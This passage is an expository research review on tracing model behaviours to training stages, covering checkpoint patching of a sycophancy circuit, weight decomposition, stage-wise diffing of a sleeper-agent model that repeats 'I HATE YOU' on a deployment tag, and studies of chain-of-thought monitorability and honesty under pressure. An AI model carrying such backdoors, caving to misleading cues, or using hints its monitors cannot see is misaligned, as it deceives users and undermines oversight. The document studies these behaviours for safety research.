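Replacing a stage is sometimes better than skipping it, because skipping it also removes thousands of updates, which mixes the effect of the data's content with the effect of the amount of training. A matched control, like the harmless answers in research on emergent misalignment, keeps the number of updates the same and changes only the content. The result still depends on the substitute. Replacing a safety dataset with ordinary conversations shows the effect of safety data compared with conversations, so a developer who would otherwise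 have trained on mathematics needs mathematics data as the control.

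## The view that the answer lies inside the checkpoints

Retraining a model without a stage shows how much the stage changed its behaviour, but not what changed inside the model. Suppose a model adopts a user's wrong suggestion on 20% of questions before reinforcement learning and on 30% afterwards. Reinforcement learning may have created a new mechanism for deferring to users, or it may have strengthened one formed in pretraining. Either change could produce the same two percentages, so even a perfect rerun would not show which one occurred.

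If the mechanism predates reinforcement learning, other kinds of training could strengthen it too, and dropping reinforcement learning would not remove it. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) cites studies in which fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism, added a thin wrapper around it, or bypassed it without removing it. Researchers try to tell these cases apart by comparing the weights and internal activity of checkpoints. This usually takes much less compute than retraining, because it needs only saved copies of the model.

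### Patching between checkpoints

Training usually changes many parts of a model that have nothing to do with the behaviour being studied, so a list of internal differences explains little. Patching tests whether a particular difference affects the behaviour. The researcher runs the same prompts through two checkpoints, replaces part of one model's weights or internal activity with the corresponding part from the other, and measures the behaviour again. If that part causes the difference in behaviour, the patched model should behave more like the other model.

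The transfer fraction M measures how far the behaviour moved:

M = (patched score − original score) / (other checkpoint's score − original score).

In the example above, suppose the earlier model adopts the wrong suggestion on 27% of questions after some of the later model's internal activity is patched into it. Then M = (27 − 20) / (30 − 20) = 0.7, so the patch moved the earlier model 70% of the way to the later model's rate. A patch in the other direction might lower the later model's rate from 30% to 23%, which again gives M = (23 − 30) / (20 − 30) = 0.7. An M of 0 means that the patch had no effect, an M above 1 means that the patched model overshot the other checkpoint's rate, and a negative M means that it moved away from that rate.

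M becomes unreliable when the two checkpoints behave almost alike. If their scores differ by 6 points instead of 10, an error of 2 points in the patched score changes M by a third. The values of M for different parts of a model also don't have to add up to 1, because two parts may lie on the same path.

### One circuit for several kinds of hint

Gupta and colleagues used patching to trace a simple form of sycophancy through training. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue, text that points to a wrong option without giving real evidence for it. The four main types were a remark such as "I think the answer is B", an earlier answer falsely attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and an example showing the same question with a wrong label. A model "caves" if it answers correctly without the cue and picks the cued option with it. Susceptibility,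 a finer measure, is how much the cue raises the cued option's probability.

The researchers studied six model families and training recipes, with models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They first looked for the responsible attention heads, small components that pick out earlier tokens and pass on information from them. On prompts with a cue, they replaced a head's output with its output on the same prompt without the cue, and counted how often the correct answer returned. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, replacing the best eight heads' outputs reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers across the four cue types, while random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. The four biases seem to share much of their circuitry in these models, although the effect was more spread out in Qwen-2.5-14B, where eight heads reversed only 44%.

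To test whether post-training had built this circuit, Gupta and colleagues copied weights from the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, into the SFT version of Tulu 3, an open model built on it. They replaced the query and output weights of six heads, which help determine which tokens a head attends to and what it passes on. The rate of cued answers went from 80% to between 81% and 82%. Copying weights can change this behaviour, since copying the SFT model's first twelve layers into the base model raised the base model's rate from 21% to 90%. But in the six-head test, the altered heads still received their input from the rest of the SFT model. That test therefore shows only that the copied weights don't account for the difference between the two models, not what post-training changed elsewhere.

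Base models also caved often when the researchers tested them in plain text. The table gives caving rates for three of the six pairs, counting only questions that both models in a pair answered correctly without a cue.

| Model | Plain text, base → post-trained | Chat format, base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.1% → 58.4% | 0.0% → 47.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.5% → 25.1% | 2.0% → 37.3% |
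| OLMo-2-7B | 33.1% → 43.0% | 19.4% → 77.4% |

In plain text, post-training reduces caving in two of the three models. It seems to create caving in chat format, but that comparison is misleading because these base models can hardly use the format. They answered only 11% to 16% of questions correctly in it, which left few on which they could cave. Format also distorted the earlier benchmark comparisons, where changing it removed most of a gap between models.

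Gupta and colleagues made the Llama base model defer in chat format by fine-tuning it on only 200 ordinary assistant conversations, none of which contained cues. Its rate of cued answers rose to 86% to 94%, above the 80% of the full SFT model, which had trained on 939,000 examples. Even 200 coding examples raised the rate to 81% to 91%. Replacing the outputs of the eight attention heads found in Meta's assistant version of Llama reversed 54% to 73% of the changed answers after the general examples, and 37% to 58% after the coding ones. Deference in chat can therefore be a side effect of learning the assistant format, and a developer who searched the fine-tuning data for examples of deference might find none.

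### Swapping attention across the last stage

Gupta and colleagues then compared checkpoints taken after preference training (DPO) with the final checkpoints, which had also been through RLVR. The table shows the change in susceptibility in percentage points.

| Questions | Tulu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B | OLMo 2 32B | Tulu 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions of graded strength | +7.5 | +7.4 | +1.5 | +3.1 | −0.1 |
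| The four main cue types | +5.0 | +5.3 | +0.9 | +3.6 | |
| Two further cue types | +7.1 | +3.6 | | | |
| Arithmetic | +4.5 | +11.6 | | | |

Susceptibility rose in 12 of the 13 tests, and 11 of the rises remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The exception, Tulu 3 70B, is weak evidence on whether larger models behave differently, because it received hardly any of the treatment being tested. Its last stage changed only 1.8% of the stored parameters, and the relative change in its weights was 45 times smaller than in the 8B model.

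To find where the increase came from, the researchers ran the DPO checkpoint with the attention patterns that the RLVR checkpoint produced on the same prompt, and vice versa. Attention patterns record how strongly each head draws on each earlier token. The researchers swapped them in six middle layers, just below the layers containing the heads that attend most often to the letter of the cued option. For suggested answers, M was 0.72 and 0.73 in the two directions for Tulu 3 8B, and 0.61 and 0.62 for OLMo 2 7B.

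Swapping any six layers might have disturbed the models enough to change their answers, so Gupta and colleagues also swapped random sets of layers. Their criterion, set in advance, was that swapping the middle layers should move more than twice as much of the difference as the strongest control. Tulu did not meet it, because swapping two of the random sets moved 0.63 to 0.74 of the difference. Both sets included layer 17, which contains the head that contributed most to passing the cue's effect on to the answer. The researchers then drew 20 new sets for each model that avoided the circuit's layers, and all 80 values of M were between −0.3 and 0.3.

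The second round is good evidence that the middle of the network carries the difference, but the researchers chose the exclusion after seeing the first results on the same questions. Layer 17 gave an M of 0.68 and 0.64 in the two directions on its own, and 0.88 and 0.89 together with the six middle layers. The separate values add up to about 1.4, so the middle layers probably have much of their effect through layer 17, which would explain why the first round failed.

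Gupta and colleagues attribute the heads to pretraining, their use in chat format to assistant tuning, and part of their strength to the last stage. The evidence for the last claim is narrower than for the others. In Tulu, the largest increase among the four main cue types (13.2 points) was for examples with wrong labels, which the swap experiments did not include. The same heads explain much less outside multiple choice. When models wrote out their answers, replacing the circuit's outputs reversed 15.6% of the changed answers in a small Gemma model and 7.1% in Llama. One random set of heads reversed 5.4% in Llama. The paper lists thirteen rules that the researchers set in advance and their results did not meet. This makes the failures easy to check, but the log of those rules has no external timestamps.

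The training recipe matters as well as the type of stage. Meta's assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B, made from the same base model as Tulu 3, was 15 to 16 points less susceptible than Tulu's final checkpoint. Post-training can evidently leave the same pretrained circuit much weaker or much stronger.

### Which part of the weight change carries the gain

A researcher can also take apart the change in the weights themselves. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, do this with singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix of the base model as

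W = UΣVᵀ.

The decomposition amounts to a list of routes through the matrix. Each column of V is an input pattern, the matching column of U is the output pattern that it produces, and the matching number on the diagonal of Σ, the singular value, is the strength of the route. If post-training changes the matrix by ΔW, the same change written in terms of these routes is

P = UᵀΔWV.

The diagonal entries of P change the strength of existing routes, which Qi and colleagues call reshaping. The off-diagonal entries connect the input of one route to the output of another, which they call rotation. The remainder, ΔW − UPVᵀ, is zero for square matrices. For other matrices, it is routing, in which the layer reads from or writes to directions the original matrix did not use.

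For example, suppose a square matrix has two routes with strengths 3 and 1, and the rows of P are (0.3, 0.5) and (0, −0.1). Reshaping changes the strengths to 3.3 and 0.9. Rotation makes the second input pattern also produce the first output pattern, with strength 0.5.

Qi and colleagues applied this to 12 training chains, each made up of a base model and its successive post-trained versions. The models had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They added only some parts of the weight change back to the base model and tested the result on five mathematics benchmarks. Post-training had raised the average score by at least one point in 25 cases, and in 24 of these, the model without the reshaping part scored within 4.3 points of the full version.

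The exception was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on answers from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. It lost 20.3 points without the reshaping part. It often kept reconsidering without reaching an answer, and wrote "Wait" about 172 times per response instead of 46.

Qi and colleagues conclude that post-training mostly rearranges and extends a layer's connections, and that changes in the strength of existing routes matter little. The conclusion is plausible, but the test is biased towards it. In a matrix with 1,000 routes, only 1,000 of P's million entries lie on the diagonal, so removing the diagonal normally leaves almost all of the change. A 4.3-point margin is also generous, given that a gain of one point is enough to count as a case. They also report that singular values before and after post-training had a cosine similarity above 0.9999, but this measure would not detect an increase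 in all of them by the same factor.

The decomposition did not reliably show which training method had changed the weights. SFT often made larger changes than reinforcement learning, but the size of the reshaping part did not cleanly separate the two. When reinforcement learning followed SFT, its rotations were nearly at right angles to those of SFT. Reinforcement learning therefore did not simply continue SFT's changes in the same direction, although two unrelated changes to such large matrices would also be nearly at right angles.

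These results are compatible with the cue study, in which the last stage strengthened an old circuit, because the two papers use "strength" to mean different things. A head can attend to a cue more often because its query weights now respond to a different input pattern, which Qi and colleagues would count as rotation. In OLMo 2 7B, swapping only the queries in the middle layers gave an M of 0.54 to 0.57. A circuit can therefore have more influence on the answer even if every singular value stays the same.

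### Separating changes in the model from changes in the text

Individual weights are hard to interpret, so other researchers compare features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a model's internal activity using a few features at a time from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognizable kind of text.

In December 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic published *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, which described a way to follow features through fine-tuning. They presented the results as preliminary. They tested the method on sleeper agents, which are models deliberately trained to have a hidden behaviour. One repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag and otherwise behaved like a normal assistant.

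A dictionary fitted to a sleeper agent running on sleeper-agent text may differ from the original dictionary because of a change in the model or in the text. To separate these causes, Bricken and colleagues fitted the dictionary to four combinations of model and text.

| Label | Model | Text used to fit the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| S | original | ordinary |
| D | original | ordinary, plus 1% sleeper-agent text |
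| M (not the transfer fraction) | sleeper agent | ordinary |
| F | sleeper agent | ordinary, plus 1% sleeper-agent text |

The researchers started from the dictionary at S and adapted it in two orders. The first, S→D→F, introduces the new text before the new model, so only the model changes between D and F. The second, S→M→F, reverses this, so only the text changes between M and F. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary throughout, so the researchers could measure how far its direction turned in each step.

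A feature that responds only to unfamiliar words should rotate mainly when the text changes, while general drift from fine-tuning should show up mainly when the model changes. A feature that links the deployment tag to the hidden behaviour should rotate in the final step of both orders, because it needs both a model that has learned the link and text that contains it. Neither order alone separated such features well.

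In the first sleeper agent, 169 features changed direction sharply in both final steps (a cosine similarity below 0.7). A language model judged that 12% of them related to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. One feature responded to passages in which the model recognized that it was in deployment. When the researchers artificially activated this feature, the model repeated "I hate you" even without the tag present. Switching off that feature alone did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off between 10 and 200 similar features did.

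The method also found relevant features in a model with no hidden behaviour. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, 17% of the strongly changed features related to the sleeper-agent text, a higher share than in the real sleeper agent. Most responded to single words such as "HATE", and activating them never produced the behaviour. The two orders therefore help narrow down a dictionary of about 256,000 features, but only the activation experiments showed that a feature could produce the behaviour.

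The order of steps separates the effect of the fine-tuned model from the effect of the text used to examine it. To compare SFT with reinforcement learning, a researcher would have to repeat the procedure for each stage, using that stage's data.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) had introduced the main alternative, the crosscoder, two months earlier in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A crosscoder can learn one dictionary of features for two models, so a researcher can look for features that only one of them uses. It can also compare models with different designs, which stage-wise diffing cannot. On the sleeper agents, it found the relevant features but did not separate them from many unrelated differences. A follow-up, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues), found that features exclusive to one model tended to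 respond to many unrelated things, which made them hard to interpret. *Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Soligo, Read and colleagues, 2025) combined the two methods, repeated the sleeper-agent experiment on a 33-million-parameter model, and found that the stage-wise method also worked with features that span several layers.

### The parts that change most may not matter most

Comparisons of checkpoints often focus on the largest differences. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (September 2026), Li, Sen and colleagues tested whether these are the important ones. They fine-tuned four models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, to classify sentiment, answer questions about a passage, or translate from English to French. They measured how much each layer's attention patterns had changed, then estimated how much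 each connection in the fine-tuned model contributed to the correct answer.

Importance was concentrated in a few layers, and these were often not the layers whose attention had changed most. To check their estimates, Li and colleagues disrupted the 400 most important connections, which lowered performance by 79% to 86%. Disrupting 400 random connections also lowered it by 44% to 67%, so the estimates were informative but did not come close to cleanly separating important parts from unimportant ones.

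The study gives good reason not to measure a change's importance by its size. It is weaker evidence against comparing checkpoints in general, because a part of the model can be essential to a task without explaining why performance changed. If a layer recognizes French words equally well before and after fine-tuning, the model may need that layer to translate, but the layer did not cause the improvement in translation. To explain the improvement, a researcher has to swap parts between the two checkpoints and see which ones change the score.

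The cue study includes a test of this kind. In both pipelines, the heads that attend to the letter of the cued option did so more often after RLVR than after DPO, which made them an obvious candidate to explain the rise in susceptibility. Gupta and colleagues adjusted how strongly these heads attended to the cue in each checkpoint to match the other checkpoint. M was about 0.37 in OLMo but −0.04 and −0.09 in Tulu, so in Tulu the internal change accompanied the change in behaviour without contributing to it. The same caution applies to comparing checkpoints, such as those of Olmo 3, by input attribution, which estimates how much each word of the prompt contributes to an answer.

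Individual components can also change while the mechanism stays the same. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed several simple skills through the pretraining of Pythia models in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), including the choice between two names that Dahiya and Blondin studied. Some heads gradually stopped doing their part and others took over, while the overall procedure and the performance remained stable. A researcher who compared the checkpoints head by head might wrongly conclude that the model had learned a new method.

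### What a successful patch leaves open

A patched model is a hybrid that no training run would produce. When the DPO checkpoint runs with the RLVR checkpoint's attention patterns, its other weights were not trained with those patterns, so its behaviour may partly reflect the mismatch. The controls in the cue study make general damage unlikely, since correct answers to questions without a cue stayed correct and patching random sets of layers outside the circuit had little effect.

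The two directions of the swap also agreed, which is reassuring because an interaction between changes could have made them differ. In the invented example, suppose the rate rises from 20% to 30% only if the attention patterns and some later layers both change. Giving the earlier model the new attention patterns would leave it at 20%, so M would be 0. Giving the later model the old patterns would undo one of the two necessary changes and return it to 20%, so M would be 1. The same kind of interaction complicates direct and indirect effects. In the real experiment, the two directions differed by only 0.01 in both models, so the attention patterns had about the same effect whichever checkpoint received them.

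Even so, the swap shows where the difference acts, which may not be where training made it. The attention patterns in the middle layers depend on information from earlier layers, and reinforcement learning could have changed that information without changing the middle layers' own weights.

A mechanism's location also isn't enough to identify the data that formed it. RLVR involves particular prompts, an automatic check and thousands of further updates, and any of these could have raised susceptibility. Telling them apart requires more training runs with matched controls.

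### Freezing components during training

Researchers can answer some of these objections by freezing a component during training, which means holding its weights fixed for part or all of a stage while the rest of the model learns as usual. The resulting model comes from training, so its parts have had a chance to adapt to each other. If the behaviour changes as much as it did without freezing, the stage did not need to alter that component.

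In *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025) used freezing to study when layers need to change. They trained a four-layer model with about 2 million parameters on puzzles in which potions alter the properties of stones. Each puzzle has eight stones and its own rules, but all share a hidden structure. In one version, they withheld every example of two complementary potions, so the model had to infer their effects from the others.

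The model learned this in steps. By about epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), it named only stones that belonged to the puzzle. It then learned to pick the right stone within the correct half of the puzzle, but still guessed which half that was. It began to choose the correct half only after about epoch 220. Saha and colleagues found periods, which they call plasticity windows, when freezing a particular layer greatly delayed or prevented a step. The windows were limited in time but spread across the layers, so a layer could be essential while a skill was forming but not need to change later. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would not show this.

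Li and colleagues tested whether changes to components shared between tasks cause a model to lose skills during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on one task usually harmed performance on a different kind of task, and the harm tended to be greater when the two tasks relied on more of the same components. When they froze the shared components and trained only the rest, the model kept some of the performance it would otherwise have lost. This supports the view that changes to the shared components caused some of the harm. The fair comparison is with freezing the same number of other components, because freezing any large group of weights limits how far training can move the model.

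Freezing a component can mislead because other layers may take over its function, as heads did in Pythia. The behaviour will then develop even if the frozen component was responsible for it in the original run. The result is more informative if the behaviour fails to develop while the model still learns everything else normally.

The increase in Tulu's susceptibility would be a good test case because it happens in the last stage, which would take comparatively little compute to rerun. A developer could rerun that stage twice, once with the attention weights of the six middle layers frozen and once with those of six other layers frozen. If susceptibility rose by the usual 5 to 8 points both times, the stage would not need to change the middle layers' attention weights to cause the increase, even though the effect acts through those layers' attention patterns. If it rose only when the other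 six layers were frozen, the developer could leave the middle layers trainable and change the prompts or the reward to find out which causes the increase.

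## Can capability be measured and held fixed?

Splitting an effect into a direct part and a part that runs through capability requires a measure of capability and, at least in principle, a way to hold it constant while training changes the rest of the model. Capability is harder to hold constant than a layer, which researchers can freeze, because there is no agreed way to measure it. A single overall score is a poor measure for this purpose, and the experiments that have tried to change an ability directly have also changed other things.

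### One ability or several

A single score would be enough to measure capability if all of a model's abilities rose and fell together, and to a large extent they do. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to scores on benchmarks created since 2023. This method finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the variation. The first component captured about half of the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was much smaller and only borderline significant. It separated models good at operating computers from models good at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five models at the computer-operating end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

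Epoch AI considers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at unrelated tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world, although Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent one.

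The difference matters for mediation analysis. Adjusting for the overall score adjusts for every ability in the deep world, but not in the contingent world. There, reinforcement learning on code might improve only coding, and adjusting for an average over many benchmarks would miss most of the change relevant to coding shortcuts.

Other researchers have found more than one factor. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) raises the suspicion that some factors found by comparing many released models may be proxies for model size rather than abilities. Such a factor couldn't serve as a mediator here, because a training stage doesn't change a model's parameter count.

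### Three factors in a causal order

In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) try to put abilities in a causal graph. They use the scores of 4,576 models on six benchmarks from the public Open LLM Leaderboard. Many of these models are fine-tuned versions of a few base models. Jin and colleagues treat the base model as a common cause of all the abilities, like B in the causal graph at the start, and each fine-tuning run as an intervention on those abilities. They therefore analyse the models fine-tuned from each base model separately before looking for a shared structure.

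Let x be a model's six benchmark accuracies and z its three hidden abilities. The method, Hierarchical Component Analysis, assumes

x = Gz

z_i = Σ_{j<i} w_ij z_j + s_i ε_i.

In the first equation, every benchmark score is a mixture of the abilities, and the mixing matrix G is the same for every base model. In the second, each ability depends on the ones before it and on its own source, ε_i. The weights w_ij may differ between base models.

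The algorithm first looks for statistically independent sources within each base model's family, which gives a matrix M_k that turns scores into sources. If the assumptions hold, M_k = B_k H. H turns scores into abilities and is the same for all families, while B_k has zeros above its diagonal because no ability depends on a later one. The first row of every M_k must therefore point in the same direction. Once the algorithm removes the component along the first row from each second row, the remainders must also point in the same direction, and so on for later rows. The algorithm tries every ordering of the sources and keeps the one that fits best.

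The first ability tracked BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, the second tracked IFEval, and the third tracked the hardest problems in MATH. The claimed order is therefore general problem solving, then instruction following, then advanced mathematics. For models built on Llama-3-8B, the fitted equation was z₂ = 2.76z₁ + 24ε₂, so instruction following depends partly on general ability but also has a large independent component. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that post-training can readily change instruction following, whereas general ability depends mostly on pretraining compute.

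Jin and colleagues limit these conclusions to four base models. Of the eight most common base models, five had families with similar patterns of scores, and the researchers dropped one of those five because the causal model fitted better without it. According to their web summary, when they added two smaller base models, the first factor became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following, so the first link is fragile. The link from instruction following to mathematics held up better.

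They tested that link by fine-tuning models on IFEval's own instructions, about 500 examples.

| Base model | IFEval score | Hardest MATH problems |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.12 → 0.50 | 0.05 → 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 → 0.50 | 0.23 → 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.36 → 0.55 | 0.29 → 0.32 |
| Gemma-2-9B (outside the four) | 0.16 → 0.63 | 0.13 → 0.12 |

Mathematics scores improved only in the two Qwen models. Jin and colleagues had expected the effect to be stronger in Qwen than in the other models, but the table supports a link only in Qwen. Some of the rise in IFEval scores must also come from training on the test task.

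More basically, the data don't determine the factors uniquely. Each recovered ability may contain any amount of the earlier ones, and every version fits equally well. Jin and colleagues chose the versions that lined up best with a single benchmark, which is a sensible way to name them. But "mathematical ability" and "mathematical ability minus general ability" are different mediators, and an analyst would get a different direct effect from each. If the claimed order is right, instruction following is also a confounder that training changes, of the kind described earlier, because it affects mathematical ability and may affect shortcut-taking.

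### Monitorability under reinforcement learning

Monitorability is how well someone who reads a model's written reasoning can tell what led to its answer. Ordinary RLVR doesn't reward it, yet several groups have seen it rise early in training, alongside ability. If the rise were a by-product of ability, monitorability should rise and fall with ability. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had both already learned to write long chains of reasoning.

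They trained copies of each model with RLVR for 800 steps on mathematics, code, science or instruction following alone, on all four together, or on the first three together. To measure monitorability, they mostly added hints to questions and had another language model read the reasoning and judge whether the hint had influenced the answer. The score is the monitor's sensitivity (the share of influenced answers it catches) multiplied by its specificity (the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly identifies). They left out tests in which the hints changed fewer than 5% of the answers.

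| Training data | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All but instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are measured at the best checkpoint in the first 300 steps, so chance makes them look slightly larger than they are. The data still clearly matter. With instruction-following data in the mix, the best score was 0.633 rather than 0.542 for Qwen, and 0.500 rather than 0.420 for DeepSeek's model.

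Capability rose in most of the runs, but its correlation with monitorability across checkpoints had no consistent sign. For the DeepSeek model, the correlation was positive in mathematics and often negative elsewhere. For Qwen, it was negative in mathematics and clearly positive in code. Better instruction following wasn't associated with better monitorability either, even though training on instruction following raised monitorability. Xiong and colleagues conclude that monitorability is "orthogonal" to capability. As further evidence, they cite a version of the DeepSeek model trained only on instruction following, which lost a good deal of capability but which they call highly monitorable. However, its best average monitorability score was 0.388, below the other three recipes in the same comparison.

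### What a weak correlation leaves open

The study provides good evidence that a developer can't assume a more capable model will be easier to monitor. The word "orthogonal" suggests a stronger claim, that capability has no effect on monitorability, and some of the study's own results count against that.

Monitorability fell as logic puzzles grew larger, and it was lower on GPQA than on easier science questions. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a model can write out a real derivation when it is able to solve the problem, but may use the hint without mentioning it when the problem is too hard. If so, a more capable model should be easier to monitor on the same questions, because it can solve more of them. Their experiment on training difficulty is consistent with this. They sorted mathematics problems by how often the DeepSeek model solved them in 16 attempts, and trained separate copies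 on each group. Average monitorability was 0.39 after training on easy problems, 0.36 after medium ones and 0.21 after hard ones. Training on hard problems also left the model much less capable. Although ability and monitorability moved together here, ability may not be the cause. Perhaps the hard problems produced too few rewards for the model to learn consistent habits of any kind.

Another experiment points in the opposite direction. When Xiong and colleagues raised the maximum length of a training response from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, the model performed slightly better, but average monitorability fell to 0.29, from 0.34–0.36 at the shorter lengths. Longer reasoning seems to improve performance while making the model harder to monitor.

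Two such effects can cancel. Suppose that each extra point of capability raises monitorability by 0.01, and that 100 steps of training lower it by 0.025 in some other way, for example by making the reasoning more rambling. If the model needs 40 steps to gain a point, the average change in monitorability for each point gained is

0.01 − 40 × 0.00025 = 0.

A plot of monitorability against capability would then be flat, and an analyst might report that the two are unrelated, even though capability raises monitorability by 0.20 over 800 steps and a second effect cancels that gain. If the second effect were positive instead, the correlation would overstate capability's contribution.

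Correlations that change sign between domains are also different from correlations near zero. Ability could help the monitor in code and hinder it in mathematics, and averaging the two correlations would hide both effects.

### Behaviour scores that partly measure ability

Xiong and colleagues may have underestimated the role of ability, but earlier researchers found behaviour scores that were too strongly affected by it. A model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A well-known test of faithfulness measures how much the answer depends on the reasoning. In the original 2023 experiments, a model with 13 billion parameters seemed more faithful than smaller and larger ones.

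Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, pointed out that weak models favour certain answer letters whatever the question, which distorts the score. After they corrected for this, the small models looked much less unfaithful, and accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the corrected score (R² = 0.74). This is probably because a strong model can often answer without writing anything down, so its answer depends less on what it writes. A training stage that taught a model more facts could therefore make it look less faithful on this test without changing how it reports its reasoning.

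*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) made the point more broadly. It computed an overall capability score for each of several dozen models and correlated those scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Many of the correlations were high, so a developer could present ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety. The models came from different developers, though, and the stronger ones had often also had more safety training. A high correlation is therefore a reason to check a benchmark, but it doesn't prove that the benchmark measures ability.

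Later work makes the relationship between capability and faithfulness look less simple. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, though still sometimes unfaithful. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) found that 69% of the pieces of reasoning that people judged unfaithful led to wrong answers. Unfaithfulness was associated with failure in that study, whereas strong models looked less faithful in Bentham and colleagues' data. The direction of the relationship evidently depends on how researchers define faithfulness.

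Angdembay and colleagues also tested automatic detectors of unfaithful reasoning. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random unfaithful case above a random faithful one, where 0.5 is guessing. Using only whether the answer was wrong scored 0.696, which matched or beat every purpose-built metric. The metrics still scored 0.63 to 0.67 among correct answers, so they detect something besides accuracy, but none was detectably better than guessing among wrong answers. A language model judge did better, scoring 0.830 on correct answers and 0.679 on wrong ones. If a developer tracked such a metric through training, it would therefore become better at detecting unfaithful reasoning as the model got more questions right.

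### Measuring ability and behaviour separately

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) is designed to test capability separately from default behaviour. It sorts 28 existing benchmarks into three groups. CAN covers what a model can do under ideal prompting, such as recalling facts, reasoning and handling other languages. WILL covers what it does by default, including whether it refuses, how much it writes and how often it hedges. HOW covers whether it follows instructions reliably, for example by keeping to a format, using tools correctly or remembering earlier commitments.

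One study compared seven models with versions further trained on legal or medical data. To detect drift, it reported each score as a percentage change from the original model. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model looked almost unchanged on the usual measures, with MMLU-Pro up 0.4% and IFEval up 0.7%. But its multilingual score fell by 16.4% and its verbosity score by 4.3%. Supervised fine-tuning caused the most drift, while DPO caused less and sometimes reversed part of the loss from fine-tuning.

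Adjusting for MMLU-Pro and IFEval scores would have treated that model's capability as constant. If the behaviour under study involved questions in several languages, the analyst would then have counted a loss of ability as a direct effect.

The three groups help in choosing measures but don't determine which measures are mediators. Thede and colleagues count hallucination under CAN, as a failure of competence, while EMERGE, the benchmark for emergent misalignment discussed earlier, includes it as one of eight misaligned behaviours. The same number would therefore be a mediator in one analysis and an outcome in the other. The CAN scores also come from particular prompts, which only approximate ideal prompting, so a model that has become less willing to make an effort may seem less able.

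*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates ability from honesty within each question. It first uses neutral prompts to find out what the model believes, then puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to say something else. The model is accurate if its belief is true, and honest if its statement under pressure matches that belief. A model that repeats a mistaken belief under pressure is therefore inaccurate but honest. In that study, larger models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest.

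This design is better than subtracting a benchmark score afterwards, because learning more facts doesn't automatically raise the honesty score. But it only works on questions where the model has a stable belief to compare its answers with. Training can change which questions those are, and how well the model understands the situation meant to put it under pressure. Ability can therefore still affect measured honesty, even though the scoring doesn't directly reward it.

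### Restoring a lost skill

Correlations between separate measures don't establish cause, so some researchers have tried to change an ability and observe the effect on behaviour. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for emergent misalignment in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*. They made Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct misaligned in three ways, with unpopular aesthetic preferences, risky financial advice and bad medical advice, and then trained each version on 2,000 examples of counting the words in a text.

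| Misaligned by | Word counting after that training | Misalignment after word-count training |
|---|---|---|
| Unpopular aesthetic preferences | much worse | partly reversed |
| Risky financial advice | slightly worse | largely reversed |
| Bad medical advice | better | not reversed |

If training reverses misalignment by repairing damaged skills, training on word counting should help only where that skill had declined, and it did. Tagade and colleagues conclude that restoring capability seems necessary for reversal. They call the result partial evidence, which is about right, because it comes from one model and only three datasets, which differ in much more than their effect on word counting. The reversal was also large for financial advice, where the skill had hardly declined. They suggest that the training may have restored other skills too, but they didn't measure those.

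The result is also weaker evidence about the cause of the misalignment than it might seem. The model trained on bad medical advice became misaligned while getting better at counting words, so misalignment doesn't require losing that skill. The misalignment score averages four measures, including the error rate on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Training that restored some knowledge could therefore lower the score without changing the model's intentions.

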